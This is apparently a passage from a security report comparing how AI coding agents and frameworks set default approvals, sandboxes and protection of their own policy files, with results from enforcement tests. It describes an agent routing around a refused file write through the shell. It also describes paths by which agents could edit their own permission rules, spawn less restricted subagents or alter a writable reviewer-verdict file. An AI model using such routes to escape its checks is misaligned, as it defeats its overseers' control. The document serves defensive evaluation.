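Claude Code's starting mode depends on the user's plan and on how they run the program. By September 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the built-in default on Pro, Max and Team plans, both in a terminal and in the company's extension for VS Code. Manual mode remained the default for:

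- Enterprise plans and API keys
- the software development kit (SDK) and non-interactive runs
- sessions that reach the model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry

The new default arrived in version 2.1.228, or 2.1.233 on native Windows, and older installations still start in Manual mode. Two colleagues can therefore open the same project in different versions of the program, and only the one with the older version will see a prompt before an edit.

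The default mode can change between one user's sessions. If Ana installs Claude Code on a Pro plan, her first session may start in Manual mode because the program hasn't yet fetched the switches that Anthropic controls from its servers. Her next session starts in auto mode and shows a one-time notice. If she had already chosen another mode in her personal settings, Claude Code would keep it and ask her once whether to switch.

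The sandbox is a separate setting that someone has to turn on, whichever mode the session starts in. In Anthropic's web version, file edits run without a prompt even in the mode that corresponds to Manual.

VS Code's approval defaults differ by window as well as by agent. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, as it stood in November 2026, lists Manual permissions as the default for Copilot sessions. Under this setting, common read-only commands run automatically, and actions that no rule approves wait for the user. In the Agents window, however, a session that works in a Git worktree always uses "Allow all", which requires no approval for any action.

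A worktree is a second checked-out copy of a repository. It keeps the agent's edits separate from the user's copy, but it is an ordinary folder, so a command run there can still write elsewhere unless a sandbox stops it. Microsoft's guide doesn't say whether VS Code's sandbox is on by default. It describes the sandbox as a preview feature on macOS and Linux and as experimental on Windows.

Choosing another agent from VS Code's menu also changes the approval rules. By default, the Codex integration lets Codex edit project files and run routine commands without asking. The Claude integration has modes in which Claude edits automatically, asks before each change or only plans. It has no equivalent of the auto mode in Anthropic's own extension, so the rules Claude starts under in VS Code can depend on whether the user opens it through the integration or the extension.

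Zed's sandbox appears to be on by default, because Zed documents a setting that turns it off but none that turns it on. The sandbox covers only the terminal and web-fetching tools of Zed's own agent, not outside agents that a user runs inside Zed. On Windows, it needs the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

Jan, an assistant that comes as a desktop app and a command-line coding agent, has the largest difference in defaults between versions. According to Jan's *Tool Permissions*, the desktop agent always runs shell commands in a sandbox. If the computer can't provide one, Jan fails closed by removing the shell tool. The command-line agent starts with both the sandbox and the approval prompts off, so "out of the box nothing gates a shell command at all".

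Jan's developers defend this choice by arguing that their agent deserves the same trust as `make`, `git push` or any other program that a user starts from a terminal, and that sandboxes often break the tools that real projects need. The second point agrees with what Zhong and colleagues found in user complaints. The comparison with `make` is weaker, because `make` follows build instructions that exist before it starts, while an agent writes its commands during the session and may do so after reading a stranger's text.

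Poolside's command-line agent is more cautious by default. It asks for approval before every tool call that no allow rule covers, according to Poolside's *Permissions*. Users must configure its sandbox before it takes effect. Poolside also warns that its path rules apply only to the file tools and that programs started from the shell may ignore them.

### Which defaults cover policy files

The table below covers what happens to the agent's own policy files by default, which the broader surveys leave out. The Gemini CLI entry combines Zhong and colleagues' comparison with the tests described later.

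| Product and surface | What a new session does | Sandbox for commands | Policy files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's machine (June 2026) | Edits the project; asks to go further | On | `.git` is read-only, as are `.codex` and `.agents` if they exist as folders |
| Claude Code on Pro, Max and Team (September 2026) | Starts in auto mode | Off | The classifier decides on protected paths |
| Claude Code on Enterprise, API keys, SDK and cloud providers (September 2026) | Starts in Manual mode | Off | Asks about protected paths, or refuses if nobody can answer |
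| VS Code Copilot in the editor (November 2026) | Asks unless a rule approves | Default unclear | Users can require approval for sensitive files |
| VS Code Copilot in a worktree (November 2026) | Asks about nothing | Default unclear | No prompt before an edit |
| Zed's own agent (undated) | Runs commands; asks for wider access | Apparently on | Commands can't change Git's files |
| Jan desktop (undated) | Prompts unclear | Always on | Hides Jan's own folder from every tool |
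| Jan command line (undated) | Asks about nothing | Off | File tools can't leave the project, but the shell can |
| Poolside command line (undated) | Asks unless a rule approves | Off | No special protection described |
| Gemini CLI (2026) | Asks before editing the project | Off | The agent could change its settings in edits mode |

Only Codex and Jan's desktop app protect their own policy files from both the shell and the file tools by default, without relying on a person's or a model's judgment. Codex lets the agent read these files but not change them. Jan hides its entire folder, `~/.jan`, from the agent while the sandbox is on, and no approval can open it. The folder holds model-provider keys, hooks and each project's permission file. The agent can still save notes through separate memory tools, so Jan keeps rules separate from working memory, which OpenClaw does not.

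This protection depends on the sandbox. In Jan's command-line version, the file tools still refuse paths outside the project, and `~/.jan` is normally outside it. But shell commands run with all of the user's own access and need no approval.

A reasonable general default can leave policy files exposed, as in Poolside. Its "Accept edits" mode approves all writes inside the workspace, and two of Poolside's three settings files are in the project's `.poolside` folder. Poolside lists no exception for them. It combines the allow rules from all three files, so a rule the agent added to a project file could later approve commands the user has never seen. A deny rule for the folder would protect it from the file tools, but the user would still have to disable the shell or use the sandbox to protect it from shell commands.

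In most of the other rows, a person or a model decides. Claude Code's default changed in August 2026, and for many users a write to `.claude` now goes to the classifier instead of producing a prompt, unless they add an ask rule. Given how often testers approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's own experiment, the average user may be no worse off, but users who always read these prompts have lost a safeguard without changing a setting.

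### Developer frameworks

A framework supplies parts that developers use to build their own agents, so for frameworks, "default" means what a tool does if the developer connects it to the model and adds nothing else.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* covers several frameworks, and in each of them the developer writes the controls:

| Framework | Controls the survey records |
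|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | A pause in which a person can approve, edit or reject an action; approval middleware; limits on tools |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Reviews at checkpoints; requests for help when the agent's confidence falls |
| CrewAI | Tool lists for each task; a model that checks output |
| Google's Agent Development Kit | Limits on account access; an isolated environment for running code |

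The survey records that these controls are available. It doesn't establish whether a ready-made file tool requires approval when the developer hasn't added a gate, and its tables don't include LlamaIndex or OpenAI's Agents SDK.

In Khan's tests of approval gates, none of the frameworks held back an action that the developer had left ungated. This is indirect evidence, because Khan used small logging actions written for the tests, and a framework might treat its own built-in file tool differently.

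Developers can check whether their version of the file tool writes without approval by connecting it with no gate, having the agent change a scratch settings file, and looking at the file on disk. Until they have done this, it is safer to assume that it does.

The policy file may be harder to recognise in a framework. LangChain and CrewAI developers usually write an agent's limits in Python as part of its program, so the governance-critical file is the source code that enforces them. If the file tool can write to the folder that holds this code, the agent can remove its own limits, and the change would normally take effect the next time the program starts. A developer could prevent this by running the agent under an account that can read the program but can't change it.

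### Tests of enforcement

*Ring-0 by Default*, from October 2026, tested what three command-line agents did in practice: Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. In some runs, the researchers replaced the model with a script that issued tool calls, to test whether the harness would block an action regardless of the model's judgment. In others, a real model chose the actions, and the researchers ran each of those cases five times. They judged the outcome from the files in the container and counted a block only if the agent had attempted the action.

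The table shows the main results for file writes. "Bypass" is the mode with the fewest checks, and "edits" is the mode that approves ordinary file edits.

| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool writes outside the project in bypass mode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shell writes outside the project in bypass mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent writes its own settings file in edits mode | No | No | Yes |
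| Agent writes its own settings file in bypass mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Gemini CLI's file tool enforced its boundary even in bypass mode, including against symbolic links. This made little difference, because with a real model in control, the agent used the shell to write the file outside the boundary in all five runs, without an attacker suggesting it. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had refused.

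The researchers conclude that these products enforce limits in individual tools rather than on the whole process. This conclusion applies to Codex mainly in bypass mode, because its default and edits modes use a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Claude Code relies on an approval prompt in those two modes.

The results for settings files match the vendors' documentation for Claude Code and Codex. Both protect their policy files in edits mode but not in bypass mode. Gemini CLI didn't protect its settings file in edits mode, so a user who only wanted to stop approving routine edits would also have let the agent edit its settings. The agent could write the file, but the test didn't cover whether Gemini CLI then applied the new settings.

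Five runs per case are too few for a precise rate. Even when all five runs had the same outcome, the researchers' 95% interval for its true rate started at 57%. All the real-model runs used gpt-6.1-sol. Using one model makes the three harnesses easier to compare, but most users of Claude Code or Gemini CLI would have a different one.

In all 45 runs, a subagent could write outside the project exactly when its parent could. Subagents therefore inherit the default, whether it is strict or loose. Some products document different behavior. Jan gives a subagent only a subset of its parent's tools. In Poolside, a subagent of a session in Auto mode uses Accept edits instead, and the classifier does not check its requests.

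*Ring-0 by Default* also tested the automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex by giving the harness broken replies, empty replies or no reply. Both products blocked the action in every case, after one to three minutes of retries, which supports their documentation. The paper also found a weakness that the documentation doesn't mention, which is that Codex stores its reviewer's verdict in a file the agent can write to. The paper didn't test whether changing that file would affect a decision, but the file is a good candidate for the list of protected paths.

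### Modes that skip the checks

Most of these products have a mode that turns off approval prompts, and some of these modes also turn off the sandbox. Their names usually include a warning word such as "dangerously" or "unsafe", but many Claude Code users start in such a mode.

| Product | Mode or setting | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `bypassPermissions` | Deny rules, ask rules and a prompt before certain deletions |
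| Codex | `--yolo` | Neither the sandbox nor approvals |
| VS Code Copilot | Allow all, Autopilot | The sandbox, if it is on |
| Poolside | `--unsafe-auto-allow` | Deny rules |
| Zed | `allow_unsandboxed` | Tool permissions |
| Jan command line | None needed, as prompts and sandbox start off | Path checks and a full ban on tool-server tools, if set |

Even in `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code prompts the user before running a command that would delete the home folder or the root of the disk, but it does not prompt before an edit to the permission rules. Deleting a home folder is worse than most edits to a settings file, but it is also easier to notice. A user who wants a firm limit on settings edits in this mode needs a deny rule.

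Vendors recommend these modes for containers, which limit the damage. Containers protect the host computer more than the agent's configuration. OpenAI suggests running Codex with full access inside a container when the container blocks Codex's own sandbox. Without the sandbox, `.codex` is no longer read-only, so the agent can modify any copy of that folder in the container. OpenAI also warns that a malicious project could steal whatever the container holds, including Codex's credentials.

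Several products save the choice to skip checks in a settings file. Zed keeps its setting in `settings.json`, and VS Code has a user setting that approves all tools in every workspace, so changing one value can remove the prompts from later sessions. Both VS Code and Claude Code show a warning the first time someone turns on such a mode interactively. Claude Code saves the user's acceptance in their personal settings and doesn't show the warning again. It shows no warning in non-interactive runs.

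A Claude Code session can't switch to `bypassPermissions` mode unless the user made the mode available at the start. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in this mode under an administrator's account, except inside a sandbox it recognises. In auto mode, the classifier's default rules block the agent from launching a second agent with permission checks or the sandbox turned off. Without that rule, an agent could hand a forbidden task to a less restricted copy of itself.

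Organisations can forbid some of these modes. An administrator can disable `bypassPermissions` through Claude Code's managed settings and can disable auto mode separately. Codex's managed requirements can exclude full access. VS Code lets an organisation block individual permission levels, which still appear in the menu but can't be selected. These managed settings also disable the Claude and Codex integrations in VS Code, presumably because Copilot's limits wouldn't apply to them.

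Individual users have fewer options. Since version 2.1.248, Claude Code can start in a restricted session that refuses `bypassPermissions` and prevents the classifier from approving writes to protected paths. The guides for Jan, Poolside and Zed describe no comparable lock. Users can choose stricter settings in those three products, but anyone who can edit the settings can loosen them again.

### Conflicting accounts and closed products

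Some descriptions of these defaults contradict each other. According to the start of Jan's guide, writes and shell commands stop and ask, and the default is "Prompts". According to a passage near the end, approval prompts are opt-in and Jan approves every call by default. The comparison above follows the later passage because it is more specific about the command-line agent, but someone who read only the first page would expect approval prompts that are off by default.

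Other conflicts arise because a source is out of date or because sources define terms differently. Zhong and colleagues list Landlock as Codex's sandbox on Linux, while OpenAI says Codex switched to Bubblewrap in version 0.115. They also list Codex as denying writes outside the project, while OpenAI says it asks for approval. Both can be true, because the sandbox can refuse a write and Codex can then ask to run the command outside the sandbox. In practice, Codex therefore asks the user by default before changing a settings file in their home folder.

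*Ring-0 by Default* initially concluded from documentation and source code that resuming a session would restore its permissions. Testing showed that the conversation and scheduled tasks returned but the permission mode did not. Users who chose a strict mode should therefore check it when they resume a session.

A VS Code user can mark a command as always requiring approval, but a prompt may not appear every time. Microsoft documents that in Copilot sessions, the program may approve a read-only or sandboxed command before checking that rule. The program treats the sandbox as enough protection, but the user may have wanted to see every use of the command.

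Less is known about closed products. The survey of 21 systems relied on public documents, blog posts and incident reports, and its researchers acknowledge that vendors may have undisclosed controls. The survey reports that Cursor protects dotfiles (files whose names begin with a dot, which often hold settings), but doesn't specify which ones or whether a shell command can bypass the protection. Devin and Manus work in isolated environments. The survey describes the boundary around each agent but not whether the agent can change its own instructions inside it.

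The researchers could test Claude Code even though its source code is closed, because it runs on the user's machine, where a script can replace the model. An outsider can't easily do that with a service that runs on its vendor's computers.

Vendors can also change defaults from their own servers, without the user installing anything. Anthropic, for example, can turn off auto mode or choose a different model as the classifier. A test result therefore needs a date as well as a version number. Organisations may also need to repeat their own tests of which writes the product blocks, even if the version hasn't changed.
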